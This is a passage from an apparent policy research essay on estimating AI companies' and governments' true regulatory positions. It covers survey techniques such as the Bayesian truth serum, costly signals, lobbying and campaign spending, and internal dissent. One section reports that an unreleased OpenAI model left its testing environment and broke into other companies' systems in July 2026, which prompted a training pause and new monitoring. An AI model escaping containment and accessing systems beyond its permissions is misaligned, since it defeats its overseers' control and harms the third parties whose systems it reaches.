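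Another option is a list experiment, which lets people reveal something as a group without any individual admitting it. A researcher gives half of a group of lobbyists four harmless statements and asks how many are true of their employer, but not which ones. The other half gets the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "My employer would accept a licensing law that it publicly opposes." If the first half averages 2.0 and the second 2.4, about 40% of employers in the second half would accept such a law. But with 50 lobbyists in each half and a standard deviation of 1 in their answers, the margin of error is about 39 percentage points either way. A larger sample would give a more precise figure for lobbyists' employers in general, but it wouldn't show where any particular company stands.

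Asking people about their peers has a similar limitation. *The Use of Questionable Research Practices to Survive in Academia* reports that 31% of surveyed PhD candidates admitted to gift authorship, which is naming someone as an author who hadn't earned it. Respondents expected that 40% of their colleagues did it and that only 42% of those would admit it. Dividing the share who admitted it by the expected rate of admission gives an estimated prevalence of about 73%, while a more conservative calculation gives 46%. An AI policy researcher could ask lobbyists how many firms in their sector exaggerate, but the answer would depend just as heavily on the lobbyists' guesses.

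The best evidence of what a particular actor wants is often a private statement it didn't expect to become public, such as Anthropic's leaked October draft. But actors may also tailor what they tell lawmakers, and somebody chose to leak that document and not others.

### Paying people to be honest

Some researchers have tried to reward honesty even when nobody can check the answers. The best-known method is the Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec of MIT proposed in 2004. Each respondent answers a multiple-choice question and predicts what share of respondents will give each answer. An answer scores well if it turns out to be more common than people predicted:

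> score = ln(share who gave the answer ÷ average predicted share)

The average is a geometric mean, so predictions of 5% and 20% average 10%. Suppose experts are asked whether Company A would accept a licensing law. If 30% say yes but the average prediction for yes was 10%, each expert who said yes scores ln(30/10), or about 1.10. If the average prediction for no was 90%, each of the 70% who said no scores ln(70/90), or about −0.25. Respondents also earn points for accurate predictions, which gives them a reason to predict carefully.

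The Bayesian Truth Serum rewards honesty because people treat their own views as evidence of what others think. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* (Weaver and Prelec, 2013) gives the example of exaggerating tax deductions. People who have done it tend to give higher estimates of how common it is than people who haven't. Each group therefore expects its own answer to be more common than the average prediction, and the method rewards such answers.

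The method could be useful when a few experts know something that the rest don't. Suppose two of nine experts have learned in private talks that Company A would let the government suspend a released model, and they predict that 40% of the panel will say so. The other seven think it wouldn't and predict 5%. Each of the two scores about 1.03, and each of the seven about −0.10. A model that estimates experts' reliability might have marked the two down for disagreeing with the majority. But two consultants who agreed to repeat a client's line and also predicted 40% would score just as well.

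The proof that honest answers score best requires all respondents to start with the same beliefs and update them rationally, and people with the same opinion to make the same predictions. Everyone must expect the others to answer truthfully, and the group must be large enough that no single answer matters much. Weaver and Prelec doubt that any real survey would meet all these conditions. On a panel of nine, one expert who switches to the minority answer raises its share from 22% to 33% and its score by about 0.4. A small panel may still work, since scores in one of Weaver and Prelec's experiments were fairly stable as the sample grew from 10 people to about 36. But those scores were averages over 60 questions, far more than a placement survey could ask. Lehmann describes later versions that work with as few as three people.

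Respondents may also learn to coordinate on false answers that pay better. Lehmann describes a test of a related method in which online participants who played repeatedly for money soon did this, and ended up less honest than people who received a flat fee. Experts on AI policy often know one another, which would make coordination easier.

The most serious problem for AI policy is that these methods assume respondents care only about the reward, not about how anyone uses their answers. Lehmann says advisers who want to influence a decision need different methods. A licensing law could cost a company millions of dollars, so a $25 bonus won't change what its lobbyist says. A reward for honesty also can't help an expert who doesn't know what the company wants, which was the difficulty in the DEU experiment.

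### Tests on real respondents

In Weaver and Prelec's first experiment, 133 people said which of 72 names and terms they recognised. The researchers had made up 24 of these, so anyone who claimed to recognise one was wrong or lying. The control group claimed to recognise 20% of the invented items, compared with 42% among people paid 10 cents for every item they said they recognised. The figure was 14% among people told that honest answers would improve their chances of a $25 bonus, whether or not they were also paid the 10 cents. That is an impressive result, but the researchers had deliberately made honesty more profitable than lying. On average, the bonus was worth about $8.33 to an honest person, while claiming to recognise everything would have earned about $4.17 extra.

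*Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments* (Frank, Cebrian and colleagues, 2017) tested the method on thousands of people. Participants flipped a coin five times and earned a cent for every head they reported. Honest reports would have been about 50% tails. The control group reported 43% and the truth-serum group 47%, so the method removed a little over half of the bias. In a similar experiment with dice, the method made reports more honest, but they were still clearly skewed towards high numbers.

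A more recent test found the opposite. Neville and Williams (2025), in *Does Truth Pay?*, asked 877 people whether they agreed with socially undesirable statements, and fixed their hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data. They expected the truth serum to make people agree with more of the statements, but those who received it agreed with fewer than the control group did. Paying part of the bonus halfway through, to build trust, made no significant difference.

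Neville and Williams treat more admissions as a sign of more honesty. That is plausible for embarrassing opinions, but people can also mistakenly admit to things they haven't done. *More is not always better* describes a way to check whether indirect questioning causes this. The researchers had 6,505 people play dice games in which they could earn money by cheating, then asked whether they had cheated, directly or with one of three indirect techniques. Because the researchers could estimate or observe the cheating, they could look for false confessions as well as false denials. In AI policy, nobody knows the true positions, so a survey that got more companies to "admit" to wanting weak rules might have done so only by confusing them.

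Lehmann's review covers more than 25 methods and doesn't yet recommend using any of them for policy. Most are too complicated for respondents to see why honest answers would earn them more. Most tests of the truth serum simply told people that honesty would earn more, and Lehmann finds that this statement alone reliably improves accuracy. In the experiment on donations, it cut the share of students who said they would vote for a hypothetical donation from 81% to 66%, compared with 40% when the money was real. The effect appeared only among women and people new to experiments, so it may not work on a panel of veteran lobbyists. The statement may also be untrue, because honesty earns the most only if everyone else is honest too.

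### When the map is public

A published map of positions gives actors a new reason to misstate them. A company benefits from appearing near the middle if lawmakers and journalists use the map to decide who is reasonable, but near one end if a ministry uses it to work out a compromise. The company can brief friendly experts, encourage them to join the panel, or release a carefully worded statement just before the survey opens.

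A few friendly panelists can shift an expert panel's estimate. The nine experts' placements of Company A had a mean of 40 and a median of 30. If the company persuaded three friendly consultants to join the panel and answer 70, the mean would rise to 47.5, but the median only to 32.5.

Publishing the map can also make actors less candid. If an expert reveals that the Trade Association would choose 30, and the map shows this while a bill is in committee, the association loses its bargaining advantage and will be more careful about who learns its views next time. Experts who have read last year's map may also repeat its scores, so the new round would appear to confirm the old one without adding any evidence.

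Survey teams can make it harder for actors to misstate what they want. They can ask what actors wanted on a date before the survey was announced, so that nobody could prepare a statement for it. They can also choose the panel instead of accepting volunteers. The strongest protection is to publish only documented positions until the decision is over, and then release estimates of what actors would really accept. The delay makes those estimates useless to anyone trying to influence that decision, including campaigners who couldn't afford to commission a private survey.

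## Do actors behave as their stated positions predict?

Company A can misstate its position to experts, but eventually it has to act, for example by backing an amendment, paying for a campaign or signing a contract with a testing firm. Some of these actions are more likely if it really wants a rule at 50 than if it wants 30. Researchers can therefore check a placement survey against what actors do next. A similar check on EU governments found that their positions in filmed Council debates predicted their later votes. Nobody seems to have done this for frontier AI. The public record suggests that a company's statements about a named bill predict its behaviour fairly well for some months, while its statements of principle predict very little.

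### Predicting first and checking later

Researchers have to record and date the experts' placements before the actions happen. Checking them against actions the experts already knew about would not test whether the placements predict behavior. If publishing the placements might disturb a negotiation, researchers can keep a sealed, dated copy instead.

The researchers then write down what each placement predicts the actor will do. If Company A is placed at 50, they might predict that in the coming year it will support an amendment requiring published test results, publish its own results before any law requires it, and give no money to groups that oppose the bill. Each prediction needs a deadline and a rule for deciding whether it came true. "Supports responsible regulation" is too vague to test because almost anything would count. People who haven't seen the placements should do the scoring,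 because someone who knows Company A was placed at 50 will tend to read a vague press release as support.

The experts can also give each action a probability, which allows a Brier score:

> score = average of (probability − result)²

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which is 1 if the action happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. If the experts give each of ten actions an 80% chance and eight happen, they score 0.16. Giving every action a 50% chance scores 0.25. A harder baseline to beat is the rule of thumb that companies oppose any binding rule a legislature is about to pass. If the placements don't predict actions better than this rule of thumb, they weren't worth collecting.

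### What an action costs

An action is good evidence that an actor holds a position if actors who don't hold it would be unlikely to take that action. Suppose a forecaster thinks Company A is equally likely to want 30 or 50 on a policy scale, and the company signs an open letter calling for published test results. A company that wanted 50 might sign 90% of the time, and one that wanted 30 might sign 60% of the time, because signing is easy. The signature therefore raises the chance that Company A wants 50 only from 50% to 60%.

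Now suppose Company A signs a contract to publish every outside test, with a heavy penalty for leaving one out. If half the companies that wanted 50 would sign, but only 5% of those that wanted 30 would, signing raises the chance that Company A wants 50 from 50% to 91%. Declining is weaker evidence and lowers the chance only to 34%, because half the companies that wanted 50 would decline too.

The table ranks actions from cheap to expensive.

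| Action | Main cost | Example in AI policy |
|---|---|---|
| Signing an open letter | Almost none | The 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI |
| Endorsing a named bill | Goodwill among allies who oppose it | Anthropic's support for California's SB 53 |
| Publishing data that rivals can use | Some competitive advantage | OpenAI's release of its training scores |
| Paying for a political campaign | Money and bad publicity | Donations before the 2026 midterms |
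| Delaying a model | Time lost to rivals | OpenAI's training pause in August 2026 |
| Accepting a binding duty it could have avoided | Money and control, for years | Signing the EU code of practice is a partial case |

Which actions are most expensive depends on the actor. According to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic are each worth close to $1 trillion. A $25 million donation is about 0.0025% of that, whereas delaying a flagship model by a month could cost either company far more. For a small campaign group, breaking with its main funder would be expensive.

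### The record on AI laws

Signing a public statement takes little effort and, as the 2023 statement on AI extinction risk shows, predicts little about what the signer will do later. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Fifteen months later, California's legislature was about to pass SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to guard against catastrophic harm, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. OpenAI and Google opposed the bill, and Anthropic gave it lukewarm support. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

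Its successor, SB 53, requires less. Large developers must publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025 (Mintz, 2025), shortly after Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. New York's RAISE Act, which became law that December, is similar. In July 2025 the EU published a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how companies can meet their duties under the AI Act.

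| Issue | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024) | Opposed | Asked for changes, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Opposed |
| SB 53 (2025) | Wanted existing agreements to count as compliance | Endorsed | Called it a positive step once Newsom had signed it |
| Federal override of state laws (2025) | Asked for it | Opposed the ten-year moratorium | Asked for it |
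| EU code of practice (2025) | Signed | Signed | Refused |

**OpenAI** is the hardest of the three to predict from its statements. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable models. Experts who relied on that testimony would have placed the company near 100 on the testing scale and expected it to support SB 1047, which required much less than a licence. OpenAI opposed the bill, saying that such rules should come from the federal government.

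That explanation worked as a prediction for a year. In August 2025, while SB 53 was pending, OpenAI (2025) wrote to Newsom proposing that California build the EU code and agreements with CAISI, the federal testing body, into "any compliance pathway". According to the company's summary, it wanted the state to treat developers as compliant if they had such an agreement or had signed the code. OpenAI had done both, so under this proposal the California law would have added very little to its obligations.

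The prediction failed a year later. On 22 August 2026, according to Alex Goryachev (2026), OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 so that it covered monitoring during training and evaluation as well as after release. OpenAI cited its own accident in July, when an unreleased model left its testing environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. In September OpenAI backed four more California bills, including one on independent safety assessments and one on standards for auditors, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*.

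The accident could plausibly have changed OpenAI's mind. But it also made strict regulation more popular with voters and more likely to pass, so we can't tell from the timing whether OpenAI's preference changed or only its judgement of what regulation it could avoid.

**Anthropic's** behaviour has been closer to its statements, provided the researcher records the conditions attached to them. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued publicly against the ten-year moratorium in June 2025, yet the draft bill that leaked in October 2026 would override many state laws. A researcher who had recorded only "opposes federal override" would count this as a contradiction. But Amodei objected to blocking state laws without putting a federal standard in their place, and the draft included one. Critics think the standard is weak, which is a separate complaint.

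**Meta** has been the most consistent. It refused to sign the EU code, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. It had warned against a patchwork of state rules, and in 2025 it set up its own super PACs (committees that can spend unlimited money on elections) to back state candidates who share that view. An expert who had placed Meta near the low end of the testing scale would have predicted nearly all of this. The exception is Meta's praise for SB 53, which came after the law had passed, when praise had no downside for the company.

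Signing the EU code also adds less of a burden than it appears to, because the AI Act binds companies whether they sign or not, and signatories get a simpler way to show that they comply. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so recording it as either "signed" or "refused" would be inaccurate. In a letter to Newsom quoted by PYMNTS, OpenAI supported its request for lighter duties in California by presenting itself as the first American company to announce that it would sign.

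### Money in the 2026 midterms

Political donations seem useful for checking companies' stated positions because they cost money and are partly public. Two super PAC networks spent most of the AI-related political money. Leading the Future, which favors light regulation and a single national rulebook, launched in August 2025 with $100 million from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to Fortune (2025). Public First, which favors stronger safeguards, has significant backing from Anthropic.

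Published totals for AI money in elections differ because some count donations and others count spending. The Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog that wants tighter limits on such money, counts more than $180 million in donations from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and to groups that don't disclose their donors. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a tracker showing that the super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. A researcher who used the donation total to measure campaigning would get a figure more than twice as large.

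Leading the Future says it opposes heavy state regulation, so it should oppose the politicians who write it. It spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, in a New York congressional primary, while Public First spent about $15 million for him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) puts the combined sum at $21.3 million, out of $50.7 million that the two networks spent on primaries. This spending is strong evidence of both networks' positions and priorities.

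Bores's defeat is poor evidence of influence, because his side spent more and the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Lasher has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies, so the network that paid to defeat Bores did not get a winner who opposes such regulation.

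It is also hard to tell whose position the money reveals. OpenAI welcomed the RAISE Act when New York's governor signed it, but Brockman's donations helped fund the campaign against the law's co-author. OpenAI said that employees who donate "speak for themselves and not OpenAI", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Really Doesn’t Like the Attention Its Co-Founder’s Political Donations Are Getting*. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* objects that this statement left out the role of Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, who had advised on creating the network.

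*Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that by October Brockman had told staff he had no plans to give a second $25 million. He called the matter a distraction, while *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) attributes the reversal to pressure from staff. Both explanations can be true, and neither implies that he had changed his mind about regulation.

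Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with Public First on condition that none of it be spent on elections. Amodei personally gave $1 million to the Public First network. The condition on Anthropic's gift lets the company say truthfully that it didn't pay for the Bores campaign. But paying for one of the network's activities leaves it more money for the others, so a scorer should count Anthropic's gift as support for Public First's aims and record the condition next to it.

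### Promises companies made voluntarily

Companies have also made promises about their own conduct, which are easier to check than positions because promises specify an action. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments they made in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. On protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

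Those zeros don't necessarily mean that the weights were unprotected. Wang and colleagues scored what companies disclosed, and a company that guards its weights well may prefer not to describe how. The scores are a good measure of whether outsiders could verify the promise, but using them to measure security would penalise discreet companies.

Vague wording also makes it hard to score whether a company kept a commitment. Google had promised to publish reports on significant new models, but in March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without one. Google said the release was experimental, and it published the report some weeks later. A scorer needs to decide in advance whether an experimental model that the public can use counts as released.

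Promises to stop are the most interesting because keeping them would be very expensive. The AI Safety Index found that OpenAI and Anthropic are among the companies that have weakened or dropped such promises. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* that his company made the change because stopping alone while rivals carried on wouldn't help anyone.

Yet in August 2026 OpenAI did pause, which a forecaster relying on the weakened pledge would not have predicted. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and put its largest planned run on hold. The new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

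The pause is the costliest action in the record, but its motive is unclear. OpenAI presents it as a safety measure. Fortune (2026) reports that in the July accident, the company's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face and four other services. After an accident that serious, a company that cared about safety only to limit its own liability might also have paused. Outsiders also have only OpenAI's word for how much the pause cost.

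### Two proposals that nobody has tested

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI went further. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and that a company should have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

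Anthropic replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own curve, but argued that the measure has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. One is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, through which models learn to write code and solve science problems.

Both are stated positions, and no action requiring a sacrifice has yet tested either. The closest is OpenAI's publication of the scores, which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). That is a real sacrifice, but a small one compared with holding back a model. OpenAI's post also mentions pausing training again in September, "at a real competitive cost". But the pauses came before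 the proposal, and OpenAI decided on them alone, which is different from accepting a limit that somebody else enforces.

Kaplan's objections could be purely technical, or they could reflect a company's preference not to have a limit. OpenAI's silence about the details is open to the same two readings. One way to find out is to write down now what we would expect to see in 2027 under each reading. A company that sincerely supports a limit would be expected to name a figure for the first one, let outsiders check its measurements, and delay a model that crosses the line. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations and give them the kind of access its internal risk teams have. It will be easy to check a year from now whether it has done so.

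### InfluenceMap

The most developed system for comparing what companies say about policy with what they do comes from the climate field. The think tank InfluenceMap scores several hundred companies and trade associations on how they engage with climate policy.

InfluenceMap's analysts assess each company using a grid of policy questions and kinds of evidence. The questions include whether the company supports carbon pricing or renewable energy rules, and the evidence includes its website, its executives' speeches, its responses to official consultations, its financial filings and press reports. The analysts score each piece of evidence from −2 (opposing) to +2 (strongly supporting). They then weight the questions and sources, shifting weight elsewhere where they find no evidence, and combine the results into a score from 0 to 100. They score the company's trade associations separately and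 combine the two scores into a grade from A+ to F. InfluenceMap also measures how intensely a company lobbies in either direction, separately from its position.

As a simplified example of the weighting, suppose Company A's website praises publishing test results (+1), but its consultation response opposes it (−1) and counts twice as much. The weighted average is −0.33, or about 33 on a scale from 0 to 100. If Company A's trade association scores 0 out of 100 and counts for a quarter of the total, Company A's score falls to about 25. It would have been 75 if the website were the only Company A statement counted alongside the association's score.

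InfluenceMap's best feature is that it publishes the evidence behind each score, so a company that objects can point to the document it thinks the analysts misread. Three of its choices would cause problems if applied to AI policy.

InfluenceMap's benchmark for scoring companies is what climate scientists and governments say is necessary to limit warming. AI policy has no comparable agreement, so an AI version would score companies against its designers' preferred policy. An issue scale with concrete options avoids this because its numbers only mark positions, and 40 isn't better than 70.

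Averaging a company's public statements with its lobbying hides the gap between the two. For Company A, the gap between its website and its consultation response was the most useful thing to know. An AI record should keep public statements and lobbying in separate columns.

Finally, a company can belong to an association for reasons unrelated to the issue, and may have argued privately against the association's position. InfluenceMap assumes that members share responsibility for what their associations do. That assumption suits investors who want companies to put pressure on their associations, and InfluenceMap supplies data to such investors. It is less suitable for estimating what the company itself wants.

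### Why actions don't settle what an actor wants

Even a complete record of public actions would leave several explanations open, including that much of what actors do is hidden. American lobbyists have to report which bills they worked on and how much they were paid, but not which side they took, and many political nonprofits don't have to name their donors. The amount spent doesn't reveal the side either. *Corporate Environmental Performance and Lobbying* (Delmas, Lim and Nairn-Birch, 2016) found that the firms with the highest and the lowest greenhouse gas emissions both lobbied more than those in the middle.

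Donors may also give money to win goodwill on other issues. Leading the Future spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act. That is hard to reconcile with its stated aims if donations express policy preferences, and makes more sense as an attempt to win friends. Most of the network's late spending went to uncompetitive races, as the cryptocurrency industry's has for years. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes how crypto groups spread small sums across safe seats to reward loyalty and improve their win rates. Fairshake, the largest, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. A donation to a certain winner is therefore weak evidence of the donor's policy preferences, much weaker than a donation in a close race.

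A company may also want a rule for everybody that it won't follow alone. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives and researchers who think they can't safely slow down alone and want governments or rivals to impose restraint on the whole field. If so, racing ahead while calling for limits isn't hypocrisy. But this belief is also convenient for a company, and Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Whether a company supports a binding rule that would slow its rivals too is a better test than whether it slows down alone.

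The hardest case is a company that backs a law to avoid a worse one. Hacker and Pierson (2002), in *Business Power and Social Policy*, argue that the Depression had left American employers politically weak, so many of those who supported the Social Security Act of 1935 were accepting a law they expected to get anyway. Other scholars had taken employers' support as a sign that business wanted a welfare state. Broockman (2012), in *The "Problem of Preferences"*, examines the same problem for business and Medicare.

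The invented Trade Association wants a rule at 10, and Congress is considering one at 50. Backing the bill would leave the association 40 points from what it wants. Defeating it would leave no legal duty, which is only 10 points away. But if an accident followed, Congress might require a licence, which is 90 points away. If *p* is the chance that Congress ends up requiring a licence, fighting the bill would leave the association 10 + 80*p* points away on average. It should fight when *p* is below 37.5% and endorse the bill when *p* is higher. If a serious accident raised *p* from 20% to 50%, the association would switch from opposing the bill to endorsing it, although it still wanted 10.

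OpenAI's change of course on California fits both this pattern and the company's own explanation. *OpenAI’s Push on Regulation Could Change How CX Teams Buy*, from CX Today, reports that OpenAI calls its approach "reverse federalism", meaning that states adopt compatible rules that can later become the national standard. Forkast reads this as an attempt to make California's rules the national standard in practice. A company would have good reason to want moderate state rules in place first if it expected strict federal rules, or if it sincerely thought moderate rules were best.

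A company that supports a law only to head off a stricter one has no reason to keep lobbying for it once the stricter law becomes unlikely, whereas a sincere supporter does. If Congress loses interest in licensing and OpenAI is still lobbying for compulsory audits a year later, the view that OpenAI's support was strategic will be much harder to believe.

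## Does a company or a government have one position, and how long does it last?

Whether OpenAI is still lobbying for compulsory audits in a year will depend partly on who runs the company then and which staff they listen to. Placement surveys and the compromise model leave this out. They use one number for each actor's position on an issue, as if a company or a government were a single person with a settled opinion.

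### Why researchers treat a government as one person

In their study of position shifts in the EU, Arregui and colleagues treat the Commission, the Parliament and each member state as single actors. They study only bargaining at the European level and leave its interaction with national politics to other researchers, who often model it as a two-level game, in which a government negotiates abroad and at home at the same time.

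Treating each government as having one position suits the Council fairly well. A government has usually settled its position before its minister speaks, and it casts all its votes together. Two German ministries may have argued for weeks over a proposal, but the other governments negotiate only with the position that results. A compromise model of 15 governments also already needs 45 numbers for each issue (a position, a priority and a resource score for each government). Splitting every government into three factions would raise that to 135, and few experts could supply that many.

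Treating an organisation as having one position works best when it has a way of settling on that position and somebody who can commit everyone to it. The European Parliament can settle on a position but has hardly anyone who can commit all its members to it, and Arregui and colleagues found that it shifted more often and further than any other actor. They counted the difference between its first-reading and second-reading opinions as a shift. But the first reading requires only a majority of those voting, whereas an amendment at second reading requires a majority of all members. The Parliament's position could therefore move because it needed a different coalition, even if no member had changed their mind.

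### Divided companies

The Chapel Hill survey records a single position for each party but also has experts rate the party's internal dissent, from 0 (completely united) to 10 (extremely divided). The 2019 codebook by Bakker and colleagues separately lists the spread of the experts' placements, which measures how much the experts disagree. If experts all place Company A at 30 and rate its dissent at 8, they know the company's position and that people inside are fighting over it, so a forecaster should be ready for a change. If their placements run from 10 to 80 and they rate dissent at 1, the company is probably united and the researcher needs better-informed experts.

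Dissent ratings would have been useful for the leading AI companies in late 2026. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, who said that many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their strongest models. Some employees think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. There is also debate about keeping future models for internal use only.

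The companies' statements don't match any of these camps. An OpenAI spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow the pace of releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even if that hurt the company. Leaders could have approved these statements because they shared their employees' fears or only because they wanted to calm their employees.

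Two dozen sources can show that a disagreement exists but not how many employees are on each side, especially since worried people have more reason to talk to a reporter. It also isn't clear where the division lies. Several employees told Mills that executives were out of touch with how severe the risks had become. But a researcher named Marks, who resigned from Anthropic in September, said "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", according to Fortune (2026). He said companies keep building anyway because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. If he is right, many senior people share the concern but feel unable to act on it.

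None of this reveals what either company wants from the law, since an employee who would like to stop training might support a licensing bill or think it useless. A placement survey would have to ask about the legal issue directly:

> As of 1 November 2026, how divided was each of these groups at Company A over whether the law should require outside testing? Answer from 0 (completely united) to 10 (extremely divided), or tick "I don't know".
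>
> 1. The chief executive and other senior leaders.
> 2. The staff who deal with lawmakers.
> 3. The research staff.
>
> Where on the testing scale would the largest dissenting group put the rule? Could that group change the company's position within six months, and if so, how?

Asking about the three groups separately matters because their dissent has different effects. A split among the leaders can reverse a company's position overnight. Researchers have to persuade their leaders or threaten to leave, which sometimes works. For example, pressure from staff may have helped stop Greg Brockman's second donation to Leading the Future. Dissent may also give early warning. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) quoted a source on "real concern internally" among researchers in August, more than three months before Mills's report.

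The experts who give such ratings learn about dissent mostly from leaks, so a company whose employees talk to reporters will look more divided than an equally divided company whose employees keep quiet.

### Associations of companies that disagree

A trade association has to find one position for firms that compete with each other. Suppose the invented Trade Association has five members, who want rules at 5, 10, 10, 15 and 60 on the testing scale, an average of 20. If the association can endorse a rule only when no member would rather have no law, the most reluctant member sets the limit. The firm that wants 5 prefers no law, at 0, to anything above 10, so the association endorses 10.

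If that firm leaves, the next most reluctant members want 10 and would accept anything up to 20. The association can now endorse a rule at 20, and an observer would think the industry had softened, although no firm had changed its position. The firm that wants 60 is still paying dues to lobbyists who argue for a rule 40 points lower. Experts should therefore place the largest members on the scale as well as the association, and a forecaster should check who has joined or left before concluding from the association's new position that its members changed theirs.

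Looser alliances may not have one position either. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reported that investors and executives wanted clear rules on access to frontier models and disliked the government's case-by-case decisions. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, said he supported clear regulation but that it was hard to build with "a moving target". A survey that scored "the tech industry" or "the Tech Right" as one actor would have averaged over this dispute.

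### Which part of the American government?

No part of the American government can commit the others on AI testing. The White House relied on voluntary checks in 2026, while the two sponsors of the FRONTIER Act wanted licensed auditors and a power to suspend dangerous models. Scoring the White House at 0 and the sponsors at 70 gives an average of 35, a position neither side supports. The average also leaves out that a bill normally has to pass both chambers and get the president's signature. A forecaster should therefore enter the House, the Senate and the president separately and treat each as able to block the result.

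Departments disagree too. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story on AsiaOne, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent played down differences he had voiced between the Treasury and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over AI chip restrictions. He said everyone in the administration was "committed to following President Trump's instructions". If so, the executive branch has one position, Trump's. But departments write the detailed rules and influence their timing. The Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips four days before Bessent spoke.

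A workable rule is to give a department its own row in the survey if it could change the outcome without another department's consent.

### What did China agree to?

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Xinhua's official English report, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi told Trump that the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The agency's longer Chinese report, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), adds that Trump asked for more cooperation on "super intelligence", his administration's preferred name for AI. Neither report mentions an agreement on military AI. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasted the two leaders' approaches and reported Trump's warning that regulation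 could hamper innovation.

The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed on military uses, but he described the agreement in two ways. One was that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that the technology makes, and the other was that no major military operation should start without a human being involved. The broader rule would cover a drone picking a target, while the narrower one might not. On a scale where 0 means no restriction, 50 means that a human must approve major operations and 100 means that a human takes part in every military decision, the broader description puts the agreement at 100 and the narrower one puts it at 50.

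No written statement after the talks contained either version. More than a week later, Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. By contrast, when Joe Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, the White House put it in a statement (Reuters, *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons*, 2024).

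Bessent may be reporting the conversation accurately, since Xinhua's summaries leave out most of what leaders say. But American officials' accounts of what China accepts don't always match Chinese documents. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, the White House said in September that the leaders had agreed to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The Chinese list of results from the same visit, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), uses "AI" throughout, and in the Chinese report from Shenzhen only Trump uses the new term. The choice of word matters little, but this is one of the few American claims about China's consent that can be compared with a Chinese text.

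Bessent also doesn't run the armed forces. The Defense Department cut its use of Anthropic's Claude in a dispute with the company over safety limits, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026), so an expert judging the United States' position on military AI should consider that department separately. The United States and China had also declined earlier in the year to join a declaration on responsible military AI at a summit in Spain, as Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reports. They may have objected to other parts of the text, but their refusal is a reason for caution about an unwritten promise.

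A survey should therefore record that China has no stated position on military decisions beyond the general principle of human control, and put Bessent's claim in a note. Putting China at 50 or 100 would treat one American official's summary as China's position.

### Reading China through its experts

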